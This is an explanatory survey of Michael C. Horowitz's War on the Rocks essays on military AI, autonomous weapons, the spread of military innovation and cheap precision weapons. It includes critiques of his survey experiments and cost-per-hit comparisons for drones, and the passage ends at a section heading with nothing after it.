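# Michael C. Horowitz's War on the Rocks essays on military AI and emerging technology

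## Who is Michael Horowitz, and what has he written for War on the Rocks?

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how new technology changes military power. Since 2014 he has written, alone and with co-authors, for War on the Rocks, a website of commentary on defence and foreign policy. His essays there cover artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology (one used across many activities, like electricity), how military innovations spread between countries, cheap and accurate weapons, and machines that pick their own targets. From 2022 to 2024 he was a Pentagon official working on much the same subjects.

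### The outlet and its readers

Ryan Evans, a former think-tank researcher who had worked with the US Army in Afghanistan, started War on the Rocks as a podcast in 2013 and turned it into a website the same year. He wanted a small expert readership, or "the right eyeballs", as he told Nieman Lab, a publication about the news business, in 2017. He estimated that about 40 percent of readers were current or former military, and the rest included civilian officials, defense contractors, academics, graduate students and journalists. He said that influencing senior officials was a big part of the site's mission, and that he was fairly certain James Mattis, then the defense secretary, read it. These are the publisher's own claims, and they don't establish that any essay changed a decision.

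War on the Rocks is a business owned by Metamorphic Media LLC, according to its *About* page. Its defence technology section, *Cogs of War*, is a partnership with Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. The partnership has no known bearing on Horowitz's essays, but it is worth knowing about because the site publishes advice on what the Pentagon should buy.

War on the Rocks publishes analysis and argument, not news reporting. According to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, the editors want authors with first-hand experience of their subject, by which they mostly mean military service, a government career or a record of peer-reviewed publication. They reject about 95 percent of pitches and submissions, but attribute most rejections to people not following the guidelines. They try to find an expert reviewer for each article but don't promise one. They also want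 the thesis in the first or second paragraph and a way forward at the end: "Don't just describe, prescribe." Readers can therefore expect a Horowitz essay to have one main claim, argued briskly, with advice for the US government.

Peer review works differently. The nearest comparison is the Texas National Security Review, a journal that War on the Rocks and the University of Texas launched in 2017. Its scholarly manuscripts run from 8,000 to 16,000 words. After the editors screen a manuscript, at least two reviewers read it without knowing who wrote it, and the author doesn't learn who they are. The editors may then reject the manuscript or send it back for revision, and they aim to decide within three months, according to the journal. Current and former officials can submit shorter pieces to a separate section, whose reviewers know the author's name.

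The two publications have since separated. In August 2024, the Asia Policy Program's *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief* (2024) still described the journal as a joint partnership. War on the Rocks handed its share of the work to the university in early 2025. Klein and Maguire (2025) write in *The Changing Face of War—And of Our Work* that two University of Texas centres now run the journal together and the university's press prints it.

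Horowitz has published in both outlets. Texas National Security Review's *Michael C. Horowitz* page lists a long article on AI and the balance of power, which he discussed with Evans on a War on the Rocks podcast in June 2018. It also lists Horowitz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where he argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways.

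### Between the university and the Pentagon

Horowitz worked in government before he wrote for the site. He spent 2013 in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy on a fellowship funded by the Council on Foreign Relations, according to *Michael C. Horowitz* by Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania global policy institute that he later directed. The policy office is the civilian part of the Pentagon that advises the defense secretary on strategy and dealings with other governments. He arrived shortly after the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012.

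Two years later, back at Penn, he set out what he thought scholars could offer officials. Horowitz (2015), in *What is Policy Relevance?*, argued that people who quarrel over whether academics are useful to government often mean different things by "policy relevance", and he broke the idea into four parts:

- **Significance.** The research has some implication for policy. He thought a good deal of work in international relations passed this test, jargon and statistics included.
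- **Accessibility.** Officials can actually read it. A journal article and a blog post may report the same findings and be equally relevant, yet only the post will reach a busy staffer.
- **Actionability.** The person who receives the recommendation could carry it out, given political and bureaucratic realities. A call for the United States to leave NATO was specific enough, but in 2015 he did not think it realistic.
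- **Public debate.** The writing changes what people discuss, whether or not anyone adopts its advice. He gave the example of John Mearsheimer's proposal to make Ukraine a neutral buffer state, which provoked a great deal of argument and which he thought no likely US administration would take up.

Horowitz wrote that most academic work is not actionable. A finding about what happens on average, such as that democracies rarely fight each other, leaves officials to work out whether it applies to the case they face. In actionable writing, the author works that out for them. One of his examples was an author who uses research on military innovation to explain what the US military should invest in, a description that closely fits the essays Horowitz later published.

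He deliberately left the quality of the work out of the scheme because he considered it a separate question. The scheme also doesn't cover an essay's effect. A readable, realistic and actionable essay can still have no effect because nobody with authority saw it, or because the officials who agreed with it had already made up their minds.

In March 2016 he joined War on the Rocks as a senior editor. According to the site's *New Firepower at WOTR* (2016), his job was to review and solicit submissions on military innovation, military effectiveness and the "third offset strategy", a Pentagon effort of the time to stay ahead of China and Russia through technologies such as robotics. So for some period he helped choose other people's essays on subjects he also wrote about. His own pieces from those years were probably not unsolicited submissions subject to the 95 percent rejection rate. The biography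 under his most recent essay mentions no editorial role.

He returned to the Pentagon in 2022 as director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the title given in *Michael Horowitz*, a biography from that period by the think tank CNAS. He then became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, two ranks below the under secretary for policy. "Force development" means working out what forces and equipment the military will need in later years and steering budgets towards them. "Emerging capabilities" are newer technologies, including AI and autonomy.

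A biography of Lauren Kahn, a frequent co-author of Horowitz's who also worked on force development and emerging capabilities, gives the plainest account of the daily work. According to the online research journal LLRX, Kahn worked with partners outside the Pentagon on national and international policies and norms for AI and autonomy, and with colleagues inside it to turn strategy into budget and programme decisions. Such a policy office drafts rules and argues for priorities, while the armed services do most of the buying. The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 in 2023, while Horowitz worked there.

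After leaving government, he returned to Penn as a professor and director of Perry World House. He is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank and membership body, and directs its defence and national security programme, according to the Council's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*.

### The essays, in order

War on the Rocks' *Michael Horowitz*, the site's page of his work, includes pieces on North Korea's nuclear programme and, in January 2016, on gin. These are the ones that bear on technology and military power, together with two that fall outside the dates on that page:

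- **November 2014.** Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, direct readers to an article of theirs in Politico on how smart weapons differ from so-called killer robots. It is a two-paragraph note more than an essay.
- **December 2016**, with Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* concerns the spread of drones and what people get wrong about it.
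- **June 2017.** *The Future of War is Fast Approaching in the Pacific* asks whether the US armed services are ready.
- **December 2018**, with Casey Mahoney. *Artificial Intelligence and the Military* is about everything besides the technology that a military needs if it is to use AI well.
- **January 2020**, with Lauren Kahn. *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* is about how little US officials understand AI.
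- **August 2021**, with Philip Potter and George Foresman. *Space Norms and U.S. National Security* makes a case for American leadership on space debris.
- **November 2021.** *War by Timeframe* deals with how the Pentagon should plan for competition with China.
- **December 2024**, with Joshua Schwartz. *Stealth and Scale* weighs quality against quantity in modern forces.
- **May 2025.** *Autonomous Weapon Systems* takes on what Horowitz regards as myths, beginning with the supposed requirement for a "human in the loop", a loose phrase for a person who must approve an action before a machine carries it out.
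- **May 2026.** *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* applies his term "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons and sensors cheap enough to use in large numbers, to the fleet.
- **August 2026.** Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, ask whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer controls the launch.

The August 2026 essay appears to be his latest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Michael C. Horowitz* page showed no newer one in late November 2026. He and Schwartz discussed the essay on a War on the Rocks podcast two weeks after it came out.

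It is also a good example of how he turns research into commentary. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed over 100 members of the UK Parliament and over 1,000 of the British public. Respondents read a scenario, set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. In the version given to a random share of them, the weapon would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO intervention; in the other version, people controlled the launch. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made parliamentarians nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made parliamentarians less sure of their own estimates, and so more cautious.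 They conclude that NATO countries should not build such systems and that governments should try to negotiate a ban.

They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and admit the inconsistency in the parliamentary results, but the essay gives no margins of error. If about 50 parliamentarians read each version, a plain comparison of two percentages would have a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so the nine-point figure is weak evidence by itself. The full study may well get more precise results from the same data, but readers of the essay have to look there for the analysis a journal reviewer would ask to see.

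Horowitz published nothing in War on the Rocks between November 2021 and December 2024, a little over three years that include his whole time at the Pentagon. The job is probably the reason, since serving officials generally need clearance before they publish on their own work. It explains the start of the gap less well, because he and Kahn were still writing about the Pentagon's approach to data and AI for the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2022. No War on the Rocks essay records what he thought while he was helping to make policy. The essays up to 2021 show his views before he held these posts. From December 2024 onwards, he writes as a former official, with inside knowledge of the policies and some stake in how they look.

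### The co-authors

Paul Scharre was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, when he and Horowitz wrote their 2014 note. The two had just set up a project there on the ethics of autonomous weapons, with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Schwartz teaches international relations and emerging technology at Carnegie Mellon University.

Kahn's career has overlapped with Horowitz's. She was a research fellow at Perry World House and then at the Council on Foreign Relations before joining Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's page *Lauren Kahn*, the centre then lent her to the Pentagon as a policy analyst in the office of the deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, the post Horowitz held. She has since returned to CSET.

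The author page shows only one War on the Rocks essay under both Horowitz's and Kahn's names, from January 2020. Kahn wrote alone in November 2022 on confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the risk of accident or misreading between rivals, such as sharing information or agreeing rules of conduct. War on the Rocks also lists her as the sole author of an essay on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems quickly. Although the two plainly share many views, the arguments in Kahn's solo essays are evidence of her own views.

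### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Much of the disagreement in this field arises because people have different weapons in mind. In CNAS's *The Morality of Robotic War* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre define an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by the operator. They distinguish it from an ordinary military drone, whose remote pilot decides when to fire.

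A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, even if it does the rest itself. With the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, the pilot chooses the aircraft to attack, and the missile uses its own radar to home in during the last part of its flight. Torpedoes that home on a ship are also semi-autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre point out in CNAS's *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) that militaries have had homing munitions since the Second World War and that nearly every modern military uses them. They worried that a careless definition of "killer robot" would include all of these weapons.

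The usual example of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect to find enemy radars. It circles until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives into the source. The operators choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar it hits.

Some defensive weapons also fit the definition even though a person supervises them. The Phalanx gun on many warships can automatically detect and fire at an incoming missile, but a sailor can stop the gun. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, noted that many nations already used human-supervised defensive systems like this. Yet Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today". The two statements are consistent if "generally" allows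 for a few exceptions such as the Harpy, and if supervised guns that shoot down missiles don't count as the kind of weapon campaigners want to ban.

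## Why does Horowitz compare AI to electricity and not to a weapon?

Horowitz compares AI to electricity because he sees both as general-purpose technologies, which people can build into almost anything. A weapon does one job, so he thinks it is a mistake to look for AI's equivalent of the stealth bomber or the nuclear bomb. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), published in the Texas National Security Review, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the combustion engine and lists three broad military uses for it: running vehicles and other machines without a person at the controls, interpreting information, and helping commanders coordinate their forces. Software that tags holiday photographs does much the same task as the software the Pentagon was then developing under Project Maven to sort through drone video.

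In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, Horowitz pointed out that general-purpose technologies also produce economic returns, which a country can then invest in its military.

### Why leads should be short

In *The Future of War is Fast Approaching in the Pacific*, a War on the Rocks essay adapted from a talk at an Army forum, Horowitz (2017) had already argued that AI, robotics and similar technologies were "more like the combustion engine than a new type of rifle."

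Horowitz argues that the more commercial uses a technology has, the more companies have a reason to develop, copy and sell it, and the faster it spreads. Stealth technology, which has no civilian buyers, has been very hard for other countries to copy. AI has buyers everywhere, so adversaries should catch up soon after the US military finds a new use for it. If everyone soon has similar tools, the advantage goes to whoever reorganises best to use them. Horowitz expected reorganising to be especially hard for the United States, because a military that is already the best in the world is under little pressure to change, while a rising power has less to lose by experimenting.

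The argument depends on militaries being able to use what the market produces. Horowitz doesn't examine this assumption in the 2017 essay, which lists directed energy (such as laser weapons) alongside AI and 3D printing as fast-spreading technologies. In the 2018 article, he addresses it by describing two possible futures.

If militaries can adapt commercial AI fairly easily, many countries would gain, including ones that are not great powers. Horowitz mentioned Singapore, Israel, Australia, Canada and much of Europe, which have money and technical skill but small populations or trouble recruiting soldiers. Competition would look less like the space race between two governments and more like the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Since no country could stay ahead on quality for long, countries might go back to competing on quantity.

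If the most important military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart, the gains would go to the United States, China and Russia, and whoever moved first would keep the lead for longer. Horowitz's example of such a use was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition might need so much protection against hacking and deception that a commercial version would be little help. The United States would also be in more danger in this case, because a Chinese military that developed such software sooner, or was more willing to trust it, could shift the balance of power in Asia.

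Computing costs matter in both cases. Training an advanced system takes a lot of expensive hardware, which favours rich countries and companies. The finished system is software, which takes far less computing power to run than to train and is easier to copy. Horowitz didn't say which future was more likely, and each could come true for different uses.

### Aircraft carriers and suicide bombers

His claim that reorganising matters so much comes from a theory he set out in a 2010 book. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, a country or group needs two things to adopt a new way of fighting: the money to buy or build the technology, and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz calls this adoption capacity. Expensive innovations spread only to the rich. Innovations that require a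 lot of reorganisation are hardest for old, successful organisations, whose leaders owe their rank to the existing way of doing things. Innovations that require both spread slowly, and those who manage to adopt them can overtake those who don't.

Aircraft carriers are the standard example. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and at first saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a floating airfield with its own striking power. The Soviet Union knew this too, but it tried for decades to copy them and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent.

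Carriers are both expensive and difficult, so it is hard to tell from them which obstacle matters more. Suicide bombing is a better test because it costs very little. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz studied terrorist groups that adopted it and groups that never did, and concluded that the amount of organisational change required significantly influenced which groups adopted it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) names three prominent older groups that did not adopt it in the short to medium term: the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA. Only Fatah, part of the PLO, ever did, almost two decades after the method appeared. Al Qaeda, which was new and had no established routine to protect, sent people to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American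 embassies in 1998.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the suicide-bombing case and, after correcting problems in the research design, found that it does not support the theory. They think groups adopted the tactic because they needed a way to hurt enemies with better technology. They also dispute how Horowitz measured a group's resistance to change. He used its age, but in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, they argued that its size is a better measure. The objection is serious because suicide bombing is the case that separates organisational difficulty from cost. The Soviet failure with carriers still gives the theory some support, since the Soviet Union was not short of money for weapons.

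The theory predicts that some uses of AI will be easier to adopt than others. Horowitz thought Project Maven would be easy to adopt because software that sorts drone video doesn't threaten anyone important. He thought swarms of cheap drones would be much harder, because they could displace the pilots who run the Air Force. He already saw signs of this in the Navy. Its experimental X-47B drone could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, but the Navy spent the money on a drone that refuels piloted jets instead of developing the X-47B into an armed aircraft.

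### What militaries have to change

Horowitz and Mahoney (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Military*, write that technical progress is probably "less than half the battle." The essay is a year-end review of what War on the Rocks contributors had written about AI, and the figure is a rough summary of their views, not a measurement. The rest is mostly dull work. Someone has to label data consistently across the department, build cloud computing, and get software developers working alongside the people who will use their products. Horowitz and Mahoney also wanted AI careers inside the military, perhaps modelled on the Navy's nuclear schools, and senior officers with enough authority to push projects through, as Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear submarines.

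Thirteen months later he and Kahn turned to the people in charge. Horowitz and Kahn (2020), in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, argued that recruiting experts would not be enough, because most decisions about funding and using AI would fall to officials with no technical training. Those officials needed to know how systems go wrong:

- An enemy can poison the data that a system learns from.
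- Data can carry biases that nobody intended.
- A system can be "brittle", meaning that it fails outside the conditions its designers had in mind.
- Users can trust it too much.

They also needed a general idea of how AI works, where it was heading and what other countries were doing with it. Above all, Horowitz and Kahn wanted them to stop thinking of AI as a widget to add to existing equipment.

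They proposed fairly modest training, including wargames, short handbooks, "coding 101", lessons on cognitive bias and executive courses at universities. Their long-term answer was better science teaching in schools. They also wanted every senior leader to have at least one staff member with AI expertise.

Horowitz and Kahn wrote the essay for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, whose chairs had asked for ideas. The commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and proposed a Digital Service Academy, a college for future government technologists. The Pentagon had already published an AI education strategy in 2020, which sorted its staff by what they would do with AI, from senior leaders to ordinary users. The essay didn't prompt that strategy, because Congress had ordered it in a law that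 Horowitz and Kahn cite. They complained that its requirement covered only people in uniform.

Five years later, Horowitz still thought adoption was the problem. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, described a department full of successful trials that never grew into anything larger. They objected to a decision that August to move its chief AI office from the senior leadership into the research branch, because they thought the military would take the move to mean that AI wasn't ready for use. Radha Plumb used to run that office, so she was defending her own work. The article's main success story is a command-and-control programme that the office led. Plumb and Horowitz report that the programme produced a basic working version in eighteen months and was in use around the world six months later.

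Events in 2026 complicate the view that the Pentagon is stuck in experiments. US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, in the war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the system got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. This fits the 2018 article quite well, because Horowitz had picked out Project Maven as easy to adopt. Its success is little evidence of whether the services will accept AI that threatens their favourite aircraft.

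### Does knowing about AI help people use it?

The literacy essay assumes that officials who understand AI will use it better. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a relevant experiment on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount.

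Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the person then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was fully tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

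With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI. It rose to 25 percent for those in the middle and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the adviser was fully tested, and less often when they had done well in practice.

The rise is easier to believe than the fall. The paper scores background in AI from 0 to 1, and its coefficients put the 16 percent at a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the same equation gives about 19 percent, hardly different from the figure for the people who knew least. Switching is also a poor measure of bias, since it can be the right thing to do. The average person got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing between two answers would get 2.5. Someone who can't do the task has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.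 The paper's appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the public. They were no better at accepting correct advice. The cadets knew more about AI, but this doesn't seem to explain why they followed wrong advice less often, because being a cadet still made a clear difference after the analysis controlled for AI background, which had no clear effect itself. The cadets also recognised more of the aircraft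 in practice, 77 percent against 52 percent, but practice scores didn't explain the gap either. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training does, but say they can't prove it.

Together, the experiments give limited support to the 2020 essay. A short course might take an official from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which people relied on it most. Practice at the job, with feedback on when the AI is wrong, seems more likely to help than "coding 101".

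### Three objections

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) doubts that AI's commercial success tells us much about war. He argues that AI makes predictions, which are useful only to an organisation with good data and a settled view of what it wants. A ride-hailing company has both, because it has records of millions of trips and everyone agrees that the passenger should reach the destination. Wars are rare and differ from one another, the enemy tries to deceive you, and your own side argues about its aims. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of a military, such as logistics, personnel and medicine.

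Horowitz can accept much of this. His military-only future allows for it, and two of the uses he and Plumb promoted in 2025, drafting contracts and predicting maintenance problems, are the kind Lindsay considers promising. But AI has also done well close to the fighting. In the ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while drones that guide themselves over the last stretch manage more than 80 percent. His figures come from conversations with operators and companies, not a controlled trial. Lindsay could fairly answer that steering into a vehicle someone has already chosen is a narrow, well-defined task. Lindsay's point about aims seems more likely to hold as AI improves, since people would still have to decide what a war is for.

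Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies general-purpose technologies, and Allan Dafoe also compare AI to electricity in *Engines of Power*. They argue that general-purpose technologies change militaries broadly but only after a long delay, and favour countries with a strong civilian industry to draw on. If so, a big market may spread access to AI quickly without spreading the ability to use it. Horowitz also distinguishes access from use, and his theory of adoption capacity is about the gap between them, but he disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about who benefits. If AI development is mainly commercial, Horowitz thinks countries like Singapore or Brazil can follow closely behind the leaders. On Ding and Dafoe's account, the countries with the deepest industrial base should do better for a long time.

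Others expect advanced AI to give one country a decisive lead. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Alex Wang, another technology executive, the view that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be like the Manhattan Project, after which war would never be the same. Horowitz allowed that Amodei might be right but replied that this view makes two doubtful assumptions. One is that AGI arrives at a single moment and brings a sudden jump in power, when progress might continue without any clear threshold. The other is that a breakthrough in a laboratory is the same as use by a government. He worried that American companies would make the discoveries and China would put them to use faster. He was equally sceptical that China would attack to stop the United States from reaching AGI first, because its leaders would have to be almost certain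 that coming second meant total defeat and would need to know what to hit and when.

His point about thresholds is the weaker reply. A decisive lead could build up gradually if AI speeds up AI research, so that whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead each year. His point about adoption is stronger, because a country gets no military benefit from a system that its forces don't use.

### From narrow systems to general ones

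When Horowitz wrote the 2018 article, he expected narrow systems, each built for one task, to matter most to militaries for the next two decades. He cited a survey in which only half of AI researchers thought a machine would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. AI became general much faster than these forecasts suggested, so the comparison with electricity fits better now. In 2018 AI resembled electricity in its underlying methods, but each use needed its own system. Now one commercial model can draft a contract, summarise intelligence and write software.

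Some of the practical advice is out of date. Labelling data matters less when a model comes already trained on enormous amounts of text and images, and officials have less need to learn coding from scratch. The warning against simply adding AI to existing work also looks too strict. A procurement office can save time by giving its staff a chatbot, without reorganising anything. The simplest uses now need much less adoption capacity than Horowitz and Kahn expected, although rebuilding an air force around uncrewed aircraft is as disruptive as ever.

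Military adoption of AI may not stay slow. Horowitz's answer to the decisive-lead argument relies on the history of military innovation, in which people had to do all the work of fitting a new technology into an old organisation. AI can increasingly do some of that work, such as writing training manuals and connecting databases, which electricity and the aircraft carrier could not. If that shortens the delay between invention and use, a lead in research will matter more than it used to.

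## Why does Horowitz want the US military to buy cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers?

Horowitz thinks the United States has spent decades buying small numbers of superb, expensive weapons and would use them up faster than it could replace them in a long war with China. Other countries, and even some militant groups, can now build accurate weapons for tens of thousands of dollars each. He wants the Pentagon to buy such weapons in large numbers too, though ten years ago he didn't expect drones to matter much in wars between states.

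### What he expected from drones in 2016

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, looked at six settings in which countries or groups might use drones. They expected drones to be most useful against terrorists, in places like Yemen that had weak air defences. Autocrats could use them for repression, because a few loyal operators could replace many soldiers who might refuse to fire on fellow citizens. Militant groups could use a small drone as a guided bomb, as the Islamic State had done that October when it killed two Kurdish soldiers. Surveillance drones might even calm border disputes by making surprise attacks harder.

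Horowitz and his co-authors expected drones to make little difference in the other two settings, wars between states and threats by one state against another, because drones flew low and slow and air defences could shoot them down. The journal article behind the essay, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), concluded that drones would rarely be "winning weapons". He and his co-authors limited this conclusion to the drones of the time and thought that swarms, stealth or greater speed could change it.

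The war in Ukraine has supported the essay's premise better than its conclusion. Ukraine's air defences stop most of the slow drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities, but Russia can afford to lose them. Drones became important in this war mainly because they became cheap, which wasn't one of the three changes the essay named. Swarms come closest, but the essay meant small drones that coordinate with one another, and Russia has mostly just launched a lot of drones. Near the front, small drones account for up to 70 percent of casualties in some places, according to Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI. But Bronk (2025), in Foreign Affairs' *America's Drone Delusion*, also points out that millions of drones have not allowed either side to win, so "winning weapons" may still be the wrong name for them.

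### A war in two years, or in ten

Five years after the drone essay, Horowitz still treated large numbers of cheap systems as something for the long term. Horowitz (2021), in *War by Timeframe*, argued that the Pentagon couldn't prepare equally well for a war with China at every possible date, and that what it should buy depended on when war was likeliest:

- **Within two years.** Spend on readiness, spread forces around the region and buy as many smart munitions as possible. New technologies would arrive too late.
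- **In the later 2020s.** Buy more ships, bombers and long-range missiles, protect Guam, and find new jobs for old equipment. Cruisers due for retirement could defend bases against missiles, for example.
- **In the 2030s or beyond.** Invest in AI, hypersonic weapons and a force built around "swarms and mass".

Horowitz didn't say which date was most likely, and he wanted the government to keep its own estimate partly secret so that China couldn't plan around it. By May 2026 he was urging the Navy to buy robot boats and cheap missiles for use before 2030, some of them before 2027. He doesn't directly explain in the essays why his schedule changed, but the war in Ukraine began three months after the 2021 essay and showed that a fairly poor country could produce such weapons quickly.

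### How accurate weapons became cheap

Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) explain the idea of precise mass in *Stealth and Scale*. For decades, they write, only the United States could reliably find a distant target and hit it. Doing so took satellites or reconnaissance aircraft, an accurate weapon, and something to carry it. Most of these were what the Pentagon calls exquisite systems, which are highly capable but so expensive that it buys them in small numbers. A military also needed trained people and a doctrine for using everything together, the adoption capacity Horowitz had written about since 2010.

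Horowitz and Schwartz built a dataset that scores countries on eight technologies: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighters, submarines, surveillance assets, precision-guided munitions and satellites. The scores are based on quality, such as range, payload and speed, and not on how many of each a country has. By this measure, the United States has had a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis suggests that the lead discouraged some countries from competing with the same kinds of weapon. It is hard to separate this effect from a simpler explanation, that most countries couldn't afford to compete.

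The dataset is more useful for explaining the past than the present because it leaves out quantity. It can't show that cheap weapons have eroded the American lead, so the essay supports that claim with examples. Ukraine could make four million drones a year by late 2024. The Houthis in Yemen attacked shipping with Iranian drones and with copies they made themselves.

They say the barriers fell because manufacturing improved, guidance know-how and commercial satellites became more widely accessible, and AI and autonomy advanced. Parts also became much cheaper. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what one cost in 1980. AI matters less than one might expect. Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon.

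He and Schwartz want the Pentagon to keep expensive weapons too. Submarines and stealth aircraft can survive even against an enemy with many drones, because they are hard to find. Cheap weapons could overwhelm the defences while the expensive ones destroy the main target. In the interview, Horowitz added that the two kinds call for different attitudes to risk. A submarine has to work for decades, but the military will replace a cheap drone within a few years anyway, so it can accept that some designs will fail.

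### What does a hit cost?

Horowitz and Schwartz argue that one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets, are worth firing even if only 10 or 20 percent get through. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, an analysis of Ukrainian air force data up to December 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of a Shahed, the Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, at $35,000. About 10 percent reached their targets, so each hit cost about $350,000. Horowitz and Schwartz cite an American air-launched cruise missile that costs up to $2 million.

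| Weapon | Price | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed | $35,000 | 10% | $350,000 |
| Shahed | $35,000 | 20% | $175,000 |
| US cruise missile | $2 million | 100% (assumed) | $2 million |

The drone is six to eleven times cheaper per hit, even if the missile never misses, but the missile does far more damage. CSIS estimates that Russia's Kh-22 missile costs about $1 million per target struck and carries 2,200 pounds of explosive, compared with 110 pounds for the Shahed. Each pound of explosive delivered therefore costs roughly $450 by missile and $3,200 by drone, assuming a 10 percent hit rate for the drone. This makes Shaheds better suited to hitting many soft targets cheaply than to destroying bunkers.

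The drone's price is also uncertain. Some estimates are as low as $20,000, but the Kyiv Independent reports that hacked documents show Russia negotiating prices of $193,000 to $290,000 each for Iranian-made drones earlier in the war. At $193,000 and a 10 percent success rate, each hit costs an average of $1.93 million, and the drone loses almost all of its cost advantage over the American missile. The lower estimates are more relevant now that Russia mass-produces its own drones.

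Russia also raised the share of its drones that get through from 8 to 14 percent in the year to July 2025, according to figures quoted by the analysis site Re: Russia (2025). At $35,000 per drone, that would cut the cost of a hit from about $440,000 to $250,000.

Horowitz's other argument is that defenders may fire missiles worth millions at drones worth thousands. He says the US Navy did this in the Red Sea, using $2 million missiles against drones costing perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. This is less true of Ukraine, which also uses machine guns and jamming. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* judges that Ukraine has kept the balance of costs in its favour, although it has used up many expensive Western interceptors.

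### What Replicator delivered

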